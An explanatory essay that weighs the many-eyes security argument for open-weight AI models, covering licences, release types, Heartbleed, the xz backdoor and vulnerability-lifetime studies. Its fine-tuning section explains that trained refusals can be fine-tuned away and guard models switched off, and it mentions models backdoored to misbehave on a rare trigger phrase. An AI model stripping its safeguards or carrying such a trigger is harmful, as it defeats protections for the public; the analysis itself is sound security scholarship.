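# The many-eyes argument for open AI models

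## Source code, model weights and security flaws

Some companies and research groups keep their artificial-intelligence models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. Others publish their models, so that anyone can download, run and change them. People who favour publication often say that it improves security, because more independent people can then find and fix flaws. This many-eyes argument comes from open-source software, where programmers have made it about code since the 1990s. Judging it requires some knowledge of how people make software and AI models, how flaws get into each, and what a developer hands over when releasing each.

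### Source code and open-source licences

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python, with names and comments that other people can follow. For many languages, a program called a compiler translates this text into the numeric instructions that a processor executes. Most users install only the compiled program. It runs without the source code, but reading it is slow, specialist work, and changing it is even harder.

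A program with published source code is open source only if its owner also licenses others to copy and alter it, which copyright normally forbids. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves open source licences, lists ten conditions for them in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). The licence must let anyone pass the program on and distribute modified versions. It may not exclude any group of people or any field of use, including business and genetic research. The owner must supply source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", which rules out deliberately scrambled code. According to the annotations, being able to read the code is not enough for independent peer review, because people must also be able to experiment with changes and redistribute them.

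Most projects have one official version and a few maintainers, who decide which changes enter it. An outsider who wants to change something copies the source code, edits and tests the copy, and sends a maintainer a list of the lines removed and added. The maintainer reads it, may ask for corrections, and accepts or rejects the change. Accepted changes reach users with the next release. If the maintainer rejects the change, the outsider can still publish a modified version separately, though the licence may require a different name or version number so that users know whose work they are running.

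### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker do something the owner did not permit. For example, there could be one in Pixread, a fictional small open-source library (code that other programs include) that photo websites use to open the pictures their users upload.

1. Introduced, 4 March 2021. A volunteer adds support for a new image format, whose files begin with the picture's width and height. The new code sets aside memory according to those two numbers, then copies in the picture data without checking that the data fit. The maintainer misses the omission and accepts the change.
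2. Found, 9 September 2024. A security researcher feeds Pixread thousands of damaged files, and one of them crashes it. She works out that a file with a small stated size and too much data overwrites whatever lies next in memory. A carefully built file could make a website's server carry out an attacker's instructions.
3. Disclosed, 12 September 2024. She writes privately to the maintainer. They agree that she will publish once a fix is out, and after 90 days in any case. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure.
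4. Fixed, 4 October 2024. The maintainer releases a version with three extra lines that compare the size of the data with the space available. The announcement describes the flaw and gives its CVE number, its entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.
5. Installed everywhere, 20 May 2026. The big photo sites update within days. A manufacturer of photo-printing kiosks, which copied Pixread into its own product years earlier and forgot about it, replaces the last old copy nineteen months later.

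The three extra lines are a patch, a change that removes a flaw but protects only the users who install it. The vulnerability lifetime runs from the change that introduced the flaw to the change that fixed it, here three years and seven months. It does not include the time the kiosks stayed exposed after the fix, when anyone, including attackers, could read the announcement and the patch. Nor can we tell from it whether someone else already knew about the flaw, since an attacker who found it in 2022 would have had good reason to keep quiet. Real cases do not always follow this order. Some finders publish a flaw before they tell the maintainer, and some flaws are discovered only because somebody is already exploiting them.

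### What a model consists of

People write only a small part of the kind of AI model behind chatbots. They write the training code, which prepares the data and trains the model, and the code that runs the finished model. The rest is the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Training on many examples sets these numbers, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explains in its background chapter on open models. For a language model, the examples are text split into fragments called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and the training code measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across trillions of tokens.

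*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, trained its Olmo 3 family of language models. The larger version has 32 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. The team first trained it on about 5.5 trillion tokens of general material. It then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and another 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. Post-training then turned this predictor of text into a model that answers questions. The model learned from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and the training code rewards good results. The whole process took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, or roughly $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour.

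Model weights are only partly like a compiled program, and training data is only partly like source code. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* compares a language model with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Humans programmed the kernel, developers can read it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the compiled version from the source. A large model's behaviour often emerges unpredictably from training, and even its creators struggle to repeat the process and get the same result. People who want to change a trained model can also start from the weights instead of going back to the data.

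An AI product can have two different kinds of flaws. The code that runs the model is ordinary software, so a vulnerability such as a missing size check can be patched in the usual way. If the model itself gives bad answers, there is no faulty line to correct. A person who opens the weights file sees billions of numbers without names or comments, although researchers can learn a good deal from them by experiment.

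### What each type of release makes public

Outsiders use a closed model by sending requests to the developer's service, through a web page or an API (an interface through which one program calls another). The weights never leave the developer's control. Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT models work this way. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that the operator of such a service can monitor requests, limit their number and block a user at any time. The operator can also replace the model without telling anyone.

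The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. NTIA notes that the developer can no longer see what users do or withdraw their access. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

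A smaller group of developers also publishes the training data and code. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released the exact data mixes, a larger pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens, the code, the training logs and checkpoints (snapshots of the weights saved along the way). With these, researchers can study how the model changed during training and trace its reasoning back to documents it learned from. Another example is the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, a model from two universities and the national supercomputing centre.

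In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers adopted four labels for these degrees of openness. The table adds the closed service for comparison.

| Release type | Weights and code to run them | Training code | Training data | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | No | No | No | Developer's terms of service |
| Weights Available AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Licence with limits on use |
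| Open Weights AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Open-source licence |
| Open Source AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, or a detailed description where sharing is legally or technically impossible | Open-source licence |
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | Yes | Yes, in full | Open-source licence |

Most people use "open-weight" more loosely, for any model whose weights they can download and modify, which covers all four G7 labels.

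The licence matters to companies. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) sorts current models by their terms. DeepSeek and gpt-oss have standard permissive licences that allow use, modification and sale. Kimi K3 requires businesses that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million revenue threshold, and Meta's Llama models come with a list of forbidden uses. Courts have tested few of these terms. Open-source licences rest on copyright, and RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) notes that it is not settled whether copyright covers weights.

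Being able to download a model also doesn't mean being able to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors needed to run DeepSeek v3, a large model from late 2024, cost at least $256,000, not including servers. Many users of large open-weight models therefore rent the hardware or pay another company to host the model.

### The Open Source Initiative's definition

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. It carries over four freedoms from software: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer has to release three things:

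- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The last item is a compromise on training data. A developer must describe all the data, including how it was obtained, selected and filtered, and must say where to get whatever is publicly available or for sale. Data that the developer cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, may stay private if the description is thorough. Some critics want all of the data released, since nobody can independently replicate a model without it. The Open Source Initiative answers that this would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. The G7 labels are a little stricter, because they allow a description in place of the data only where sharing is impossible.

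Most models that their makers call open fail the definition. When volunteers tested existing models against it, Pythia, OLMo and T5 were among the few that passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible legal terms. Later surveys found much the same. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, covered 40 prominent downloadable models. Half had open-source licences and the rest had restrictive ones, but none qualified for either of the G7's two "open source" labels. DeepSeek came closest, having released some of its reinforcement-learning code but not the full pipeline. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires.

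Training data is usually the obstacle to openness, and developers have several reasons to withhold it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions competitive advantage and privacy. Copyright is another reason. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), European law allows developers to train on protected works but gives them no right to redistribute those works.

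### Fine-tuning and the two kinds of safeguard

Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training with far fewer examples than the original training used. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own style of clinical notes, or a company might adapt one to a language that the original data barely covered. NTIA notes that customising a model typically takes much less skill and computing power than training a new one. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but it runs on their machines and under their rules.

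Adjusting every weight of a very large model still takes a lot of memory. Solaiman and colleagues put the figure at 3.25 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less memory. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it, so that the model uses W + BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they hold 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4 per cent as many.

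Fine-tuning can affect security by changing how a model responds to harmful requests. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, and developers put them in two places.

Some safeguards are in the weights, so every copy of the model includes them. During post-training, developers show the model harmful requests together with refusals, until it refuses similar requests by itself. They can also filter dangerous material out of the data before training so that the model does not learn it, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance*.

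Other safeguards run outside the model, on the operator's computers. If someone asks a hosted chatbot to write a program that steals passwords, a filter may stop the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through and the model complies, a second filter may block the answer, and the operator may close the account. A person who downloads the weights of the same model gets its trained refusals but not the filters or the operator's control over accounts. Developers can publish the weights with a guard model, a separate model that checks requests and answers, but anyone running the main model can leave the guard model switched off, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out.

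Users also get around safeguards on closed models, often with cleverly worded requests known as jailbreaks. Having the weights makes this much easier because the user can fine-tune the refusals away, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts. Trained refusals have little tamper resistance, which is the ability to withstand such changes. One explanation, given by Jain and colleagues in 2023 and quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, is that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" that a little more training can undo. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples has defeated even techniques designed to resist tampering, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's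 safeguards while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often failed to show the change.

A safeguard may hold back a useful skill rather than a flaw. The ability to find the missing size check in Pixread, for example, would have helped the researcher who reported the bug. When an attacker uses it, the same skill is a dangerous capability, meaning one that works as designed and can cause serious harm.

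## The many-eyes argument and its premises

The many-eyes argument goes back to *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay that the American programmer Eric Raymond first presented at a Linux conference. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, took contributions from thousands of part-time volunteers and published new versions constantly, in the early years sometimes more than one a day. Raymond had believed that software as large as an operating system needed a small group of experts who worked in isolation and released nothing until it was ready. To find out whether Torvalds's approach would work for anyone else, he used it to run his own project, the email program fetchmail, and judged it a success.

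In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond named his explanation Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He also put it more carefully: if a project has a "large enough beta-tester and co-developer base" (beta-testers try unfinished versions), "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". He had originally written that every problem would be transparent to somebody, but Torvalds objected that one person usually finds the problem and somebody else understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

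### How more people find more bugs

Raymond's account of the mechanism, much of which he added in 2000, depends on testers who can read the source code. Users without the code, Raymond writes, tend to report only symptoms and seldom give reliable steps for reproducing them. A tester who has the code can point to a boundary problem in a particular line, and the developer can often fix it after a quick look.

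The number of testers matters most for complicated bugs, which show different symptoms on different machines. Many routes then lead from a symptom back to the cause, and nobody can tell in advance which are easy. Raymond argues that many people trying routes at the same time will beat a few better programmers trying them one after another. Suppose each tester independently has a 2 per cent chance of picking an easy route. The chance that at least one of n testers does so is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 87 per cent for a hundred testers. But if they all search in the same way, their chances are not independent and extra testers add little. If nobody ever triggers the bug, each tester's chance is zero and adding more testers does not help.

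Adding programmers usually adds coordination. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, so 100 developers make 4,950 pairs. Raymond argues that bug hunters hardly need to talk among themselves. They report to a core of typically one to three developers, and three people make only three pairs. He therefore rephrased the law as "Debugging is parallelizable". But every report still goes to those one to three developers, however many people are searching.

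Raymond was writing about bugs of all kinds. His evidence was that Linux had relatively few of them and could run for months or years without a restart, which shows reliability more than security. Ordinary bugs disrupt normal use, so users find them without trying. A vulnerability may cause users no trouble, as with Pixread's missing size check, which never affected normal photos. An attacker who notices a vulnerability will not report it.

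Linus's law still became a security slogan. According to university course notes also titled *The Cathedral and The Bazaar*, its short form is particularly well known in security. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, connect the law with several practices that security researchers now take for granted, such as paying outsiders to report flaws and inviting everyone to attack a proposed encryption standard before it is adopted. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's condition that open source increases security only if people actually study the code and developers fix bugs promptly.

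### From open-source software to AI

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published the essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He argued that open models should be safer than closed ones because more people can scrutinise them, and that open-source software had historically been more secure for this reason. He also wanted to keep power from concentrating in a few companies. But he said on a podcast that year that a significant change in what AI can do might make release unsafe. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

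The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made a more guarded case the same year in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software*. It expected public study to help secure open models much as it helps secure open-source software. But it distinguished harms that a model's operator intends, such as a cyberattack, from harms the operator wants to prevent, such as a vulnerability in a model that a power company uses. CISA thought protections built into a model were more promising against unintended harms, because malicious users will inevitably get around many of these protections. It also warned that people who receive a model's weights without its training data have limited ability to understand, verify or mitigate its vulnerabilities.

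The most prominent recent statement of the argument is the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which 25 companies and organisations published on 24 July 2026. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that a week earlier the Chinese company Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best American ones, and officials in Washington had begun to talk about a crackdown on Chinese AI. Most of the letter is about access, competition and customers' control over their own technology. On security, the signatories write that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. They cite open-source software, which in their view showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

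The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, supported the letter three days later in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). It used stronger wording than the letter, writing that transparency "has repeatedly proven more secure than obscurity", but conceded that openness alone does not guarantee trust and that AI still needs testing, safeguards and human oversight. Part of the post concerns the harness, the code around a model that lets it use tools and take actions. Programmers can read a harness line by line, so the comparison with open-source software is close there, but it is doubtful for the weights.

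### Who signed, and what they sell

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the three leading sellers of closed models, did not sign the letter on the first day. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that they would gain most from a crackdown. By the next day, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories, including OpenAI, and Google signed that same weekend. Microsoft's page for the letter lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX. Microsoft has since closed the list, and Anthropic never signed.

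| Organisation | What it sells or funds | Signed? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips that run both open and closed models | First day |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing; also a large shareholder in OpenAI | First day |
| Meta | Advertising; has given away its Llama models | First day |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Investments in start-ups, many of which need cheap models | First day |
| Hugging Face | A platform for sharing and running models | First day |
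| OpenAI, Google | Mostly closed models, with some open ones | Within days |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | By 3 August |
| Anthropic | Closed models | No |

Commercial interest explains much of this. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, every additional model creates demand for Nvidia's chips, while freely available models could squeeze the margins of OpenAI and Anthropic just as both prepare to go public. Lü (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗* ("25 giants raise the open-source banner"), adds that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years developing open-weight models. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Llama does not undercut Meta's revenue because the company does not depend on selling access to models.

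The count of signatures is also a little inflated. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026) ("The open letter that never mentions Chinese AI") notes that one of the original 25 signatories is a lobby group led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which both signed separately. Still, OpenAI and Google signed a letter in favour of their cheaper competitors, so a company's products do not fully predict its position. They also don't show whether the argument is right, and to judge that it helps to examine its premises.

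### The six premises

The letter's signatories argue in a sentence or two that a model becomes more secure because many people can examine it. This argument requires six premises.

1. Access: release enlarges the pool of possible inspectors. This fails if the people able to find the flaws could already examine the system, or if the developer withholds something they need. CISA's warning about missing training data belongs here.
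2. Attention: enough skilled people actually look. Ten thousand websites may install Pixread without anyone at any of them opening its source code. Downloads of a model are equally poor evidence that anyone has inspected it.
3. Discovery: looking reveals the flaws. Source code was written for people to read, and weights were not. Huxiu argues that the letter's signatories therefore swap one claim for another, from "transparent, so secure" to "testable, so secure". Testing can work well, but a model trained to misbehave only when it meets one rare phrase could pass every test that leaves the phrase out.
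4. Repair: what inspectors find gets fixed. If Pixread's maintainer had given up the project, the researcher could have described the flaw perfectly and still had nobody to send it to. For a model, somebody also has to know how to remove the fault without damaging the rest.
5. Uptake: fixes reach running copies. The photo-printing kiosks stayed vulnerable for nineteen months after the patch came out. The letter's signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control. And anyone who runs a model to cause one of CISA's deliberate harms has no wish to install a fix.
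6. Balance: defenders gain more from the release than attackers do. Attackers can read published code and experiment on published weights too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes this premise in Anthropic's reply to the letter, where he doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

None of these premises has to hold perfectly, but losses compound across the four steps from attention to uptake. Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 100 flaws and each step works 90 per cent of the time. Skilled people examine the parts that contain 90 of the flaws and discover 81 of them. Maintainers fix about 73 of those, and nine-tenths of running copies get the fixes. The average copy is then rid of about 66 flaws, which is still a respectable result.

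If uptake falls to 10 per cent and everything else stays the same, the average copy loses only 7 flaws. Even with perfect attention, discovery and repair, it would lose at most 10. The maintainers have publicly announced 73 flaws that most running copies still contain, so very low uptake damages balance as well. A fall in attention, discovery or repair to 10 per cent would reduce the number of flaws removed just as much, but it would give attackers fewer published flaws to use.

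The access and balance premises concern what the release itself contributed. A company that keeps its code closed also looks for flaws, using its own staff and hired testers. If they would have rid the average copy of 60 flaws anyway, publication accounts for only 6 of the 66. If access adds nobody useful, publication accounts for none. The balance premise then requires that the benefit of removing those 6 outweigh the harm from whatever new attacks the release makes possible. It might well do so, since one serious flaw can matter more than fifty trivial ones, but we can't determine this from the number of flaws that outsiders have found.

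### Three arguments that need different evidence

People who defend open models often mix the many-eyes argument with other arguments for a similar conclusion. The letter's two paragraphs on security contain at least two of these other arguments. Each can be right even if the many-eyes argument is wrong, so evidence for one argument is not necessarily evidence for another.

#### Kerckhoffs's principle

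In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later turned this into a working assumption: "The enemy knows the system being used." In a modern cipher, only the key, a short secret that the users can change, has to stay hidden. This principle is a goal for designers, not a prediction that anyone will inspect the design or that inspectors will find its mistakes.

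Hall and colleagues add that hiding a well-designed system can make it harder to attack. The mistake is relying on that secrecy. "Security by obscurity" usually refers to this mistake, and the letter's phrase about transparency and obscurity echoes the term.

The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 shows that Kerckhoffs's principle can hold even when many eyes miss a bug. According to Datamation, the flaw had been in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library with public source code, for over two years before anyone reported it. It affected about 18 per cent of websites with encrypted connections, according to Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*. The cause was a missing length check, much like Pixread's, that let attackers read parts of a server's memory. The publicly known encryption methods had not failed, so keeping them secret would not have helped.

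An open-source spam filter is an example of the reverse. It does not stay effective once its design is known, because spammers can read its rules and write messages that get past them. Volunteers may still find and fix the memory errors in its code very efficiently.

Kerckhoffs's principle supports open weights less than the slogan suggests, because it assumes an enemy who has the machine but not the key. Someone who downloads a model has all of it, with no secret key held back, and can also change it.

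#### Defenders need capable models

The letter's signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and respond to attacks. CISA had drawn a similar lesson from security tools that both attackers and defenders can use. It reported a general consensus that publishing such tools helps defenders more than it helps adversaries, who will often get them anyway.

This argument is about using a model, whether or not anyone improves it. When Hugging Face staff used open models to analyse an attack in July 2026, after closed ones had refused, they benefited even if no outsider had ever found or fixed a flaw in those models. All six premises could also hold for a model that is useless for defending a network. For example, outside researchers might discover that a small open model for reading X-rays misclassifies any image with a certain mark in the corner, and the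 developer might correct the error and get every hospital to update.

Both arguments depend on the balance between attackers and defenders, because a model that helps defenders can also help attackers. But a defender's report that an open model was useful is not evidence about attention, discovery, repair or uptake.

#### Openness prevents concentration of power

Zuckerberg and the letter's signatories both warn against leaving advanced AI to a handful of companies. The signatories call closed models single points of failure. In 2026, for example, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports. A business running an open-weight model on its own computers could have carried on working throughout, even if nobody had ever inspected the model and it was full of flaws.

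Many eyes can also improve security where power stays concentrated. Google's Chrome browser has the largest share of the browser market and is built mainly from Chromium, an open-source project that Google leads. Outside researchers regularly find vulnerabilities in Chrome, which Google then fixes. Google's control over updates helps the fixes spread, because most users receive them automatically.

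## Who inspects open-source code and how long flaws survive

People who read open-source code and find nothing wrong usually leave no record of having read it, so researchers test the attention premise by studying the people who reported vulnerabilities. They test the discovery premise by measuring how long those vulnerabilities had been in the code. Both methods miss flaws that nobody has found yet.

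### The people who report vulnerabilities

For *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (2021), Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues searched security advisories and bug trackers to learn who found each catalogued vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the Apache web server, the programming language PHP and Mozilla's software, including Firefox. They identified a finder for 4,756 vulnerabilities, or 84 per cent, and counted 2,193 finders, including both people and organisations.

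A small core of reporters supplied most of the flaw reports. At Mozilla, 22 per cent of reporters supplied 78 per cent of the reports, and for Linux, 28 per cent supplied 72 per cent. Apache had the most even spread, with 41 per cent supplying 59 per cent. Most of the other reporters had found only one or two flaws. In a typical year, about half of the people reporting flaws in Linux and Mozilla were newcomers, so a project that stopped attracting new people would soon lose many of its inspectors.

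Fewer people might find any one flaw than these totals suggest. Only 83 reporters had found vulnerabilities in more than one of the four projects. Of the 18 reporters who filed more than 20 Linux reports, 13 concentrated on one category of flaw, such as permission or memory-handling mistakes. About half of all reports came from people who gave an affiliation, so many of these inspectors were probably working for an employer.

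Raymond's crowd does exist, then, at least for four of the best-known projects. A small library like Pixread may have no crowd at all. Maintainers read changes before accepting them, though some have very little time for each. Zhou, Chen and Mockus (2017) mention a workload of 487 patches in two weeks for Linux, or about 35 a day.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL had far more users than inspectors. Its heartbeat feature lets two computers check that an encrypted connection is still open. One sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. An outside contributor wrote the code, and an OpenSSL developer reviewed it and accepted it on the last day of 2011. Neither noticed that the code didn't check the stated length against the message's actual length. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back that byte followed by whatever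 was next to it in the server's memory. Sometimes this included passwords or the server's secret key.

The feature reached users in March 2012. A Google engineer and a Finnish security company independently found the flaw two years later, and OpenSSL released a fix on 7 April 2014. At the time the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although companies worth billions relied on its code.

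Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* reports that Jim Zemlin, who led the Linux Foundation, defended Linus's law by saying that in such cases "the eyeballs weren't really looking". That amounts to conceding that the law's premise, that many people examine the code, failed. The foundation then raised money from technology companies to support OpenSSL and similar projects. By the end of 2016, OpenSSL's developers were making three times as many changes a month, and people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The code was already public, so access can't explain the increase. OpenSSL gained funding and notoriety at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

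### The xz backdoor

Heartbleed was a mistake, but somebody deliberately put a flaw into xz, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, and worked to hide it from inspectors.

A single volunteer had maintained xz for years. In 2021 an account under the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. Other accounts complained about the project's slow pace and pressed him to share the work, and by 2023 Jia Tan could accept changes and publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan added compressed files to the public repository, labelled as test data. The files contained scrambled malicious code, which did nothing as long as it stayed in them.

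Jia Tan put the instructions for unpacking that code only in the release archives, which Linux distributors download to build their own versions, and not in the repository. Release archives often contain automatically generated scripts that the repository lacks, so an extra file there did not look odd. Someone who read the whole public repository would have missed the step that made the test files dangerous. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins indirectly loads xz's library. On those systems, the altered library let anyone with a particular secret key run commands without logging in.

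Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring performance on a test version of Debian Linux when he noticed that logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz, found the hidden instructions and reported them publicly on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first infected release. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions and fast-moving distributions, and had not yet reached the stable systems that most servers run.

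Freund's discovery is close to what Raymond described. He was testing unfinished software, noticed a symptom and used the available code to trace its cause. But the discovery depended on one unusually curious engineer who had not set out to inspect xz. If the malicious code had run a little faster, he might have had no reason to look. The case also shows a weakness in the access premise, because the code people can read in a repository is not always the code users run.

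### How long vulnerabilities stay in the code

Famous cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues estimated vulnerability lifetimes in 11 large open-source projects written mainly in C or C++.

Finding out when developers fixed a flaw is fairly easy, because they often mention the CVE number or the bug report when they record the change. Nobody labels the change that introduces one. The researchers linked 5,914 CVEs to their fixes and worked backwards with a standard tool, git blame, which shows when each line of a file last changed. They applied it to the lines that a fix removed and to the lines next to those it added. Each earlier change received a weight b, the number of times the tool pointed to it, and the researchers took the weighted average of the dates d:

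estimated introduction = (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …) / (b₁ + b₂ + …)

Suppose three lines in Pixread lead back to the faulty change of March 2021 and one to a harmless edit two years later. The estimate is then September 2021, half a year too late. In other cases the neighbouring lines are older than the flaw, and the estimate is too early.

To see whether such errors cancel out, the researchers compared their estimates with 1,171 vulnerabilities in Linux, Chromium and Apache whose origins people had already traced by hand. The true average lifetime was 1,248 days, and the method overestimated it by 117 days. Its estimates for individual vulnerabilities were often wrong by years, with a standard deviation of 933 days. The researchers therefore report only averages over at least 20 vulnerabilities. They put the margin of error at 395 days for 20 vulnerabilities and 176 days for 100.

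| Project | Mean lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg (video and audio) | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| QEMU (virtual machines) | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Wireshark (network analysis) | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Apache web server | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| PostgreSQL | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Tcpdump (network analysis) | 8.7 | 8.9 |
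| All vulnerabilities together | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Heartbleed lasted two years and three months, which is short for an OpenSSL vulnerability. Raymond had expected that, with enough testers, someone would quickly characterise almost every problem. But half of the vulnerabilities in these programs, which are among the most widely used in open source, lasted three years or more.

A flaw cannot be older than the code around it, and average flaw lifetimes closely follow the average age of a project's code. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore warn against comparing projects on lifetime alone, so the table does not show which projects people inspect best. The figures also leave out undiscovered vulnerabilities. If those are mostly old, true lifetimes are longer than the table shows.

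#### What the exponential curve means

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. The share of vulnerabilities that survive at least t days is about e^(−t/1501), where 1,501 days is the overall mean. On this curve, a vulnerability has about a 22 per cent chance of disappearing in the coming year, whether it has been in the code for one year or ten, and about 9 per cent of vulnerabilities last longer than a decade. The fit is good up to about 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, which covers 98 per cent of the data.

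The yearly chance of a fix does not clearly fall or rise as a vulnerability gets older. It should fall if people found the easy flaws soon and only hard ones remained, and it should rise at some point if inspectors worked through old code systematically. Within the three largest projects, the researchers also found no significant difference in lifetime between types of vulnerability, such as memory errors and weak input checks. They conclude that the order of discovery looks random, as though people come across flaws by chance. The 22 per cent applies only to vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found, so the chance for all vulnerabilities must be lower.

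The average age of vulnerabilities when fixed rose by about 43 days a year. The researchers think this is probably because programmers introduce flaws about as fast as they fix them while the code ages. The average could also rise if programmers were adding fewer new flaws and had mostly old ones left to fix, but that should have changed the shape of the age distribution, which stayed exponential. The researchers do see signs of progress. Vulnerable code is younger on average than code in general, and in Chromium the gap has widened, which suggests that some old parts have become fairly clean.

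#### Why fuzzers did not shorten lifetimes

Fuzzers are programs that feed software huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and check for crashes. Open-source projects began using modern fuzzers widely around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected fuzzers to find many old flaws at first, which would raise the average lifetime of discovered flaws, and then to catch new flaws early, which would lower it. Fuzzers are best at finding memory errors, so the researchers compared memory errors in Linux with other Linux vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. They saw no noticeable difference between the two groups' lifetime trends.

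Fuzzing is still useful. One fuzzer, syzkaller, had found more than 3,000 Linux bugs that developers then fixed. Most of them never received a CVE number, in some cases because the fix came before the next release, so the best results of fuzzing are largely missing from the data. People also kept finding old flaws as they improved their tools. The five longest-lived vulnerabilities with a known origin were each about 13 years old or more, and syzkaller found two of them, both in USB drivers, which researchers had already fuzzed extensively.

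### Whether old code gets safer

If people keep finding flaws at the same rate however many they remove, the supply of flaws must be very large, and each discovery makes little difference to an attacker. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule this out. He studied four operating systems, both open and closed, and found no convincing decline in the rate of reports for three of them. But his data often did not show when a flaw had first appeared.

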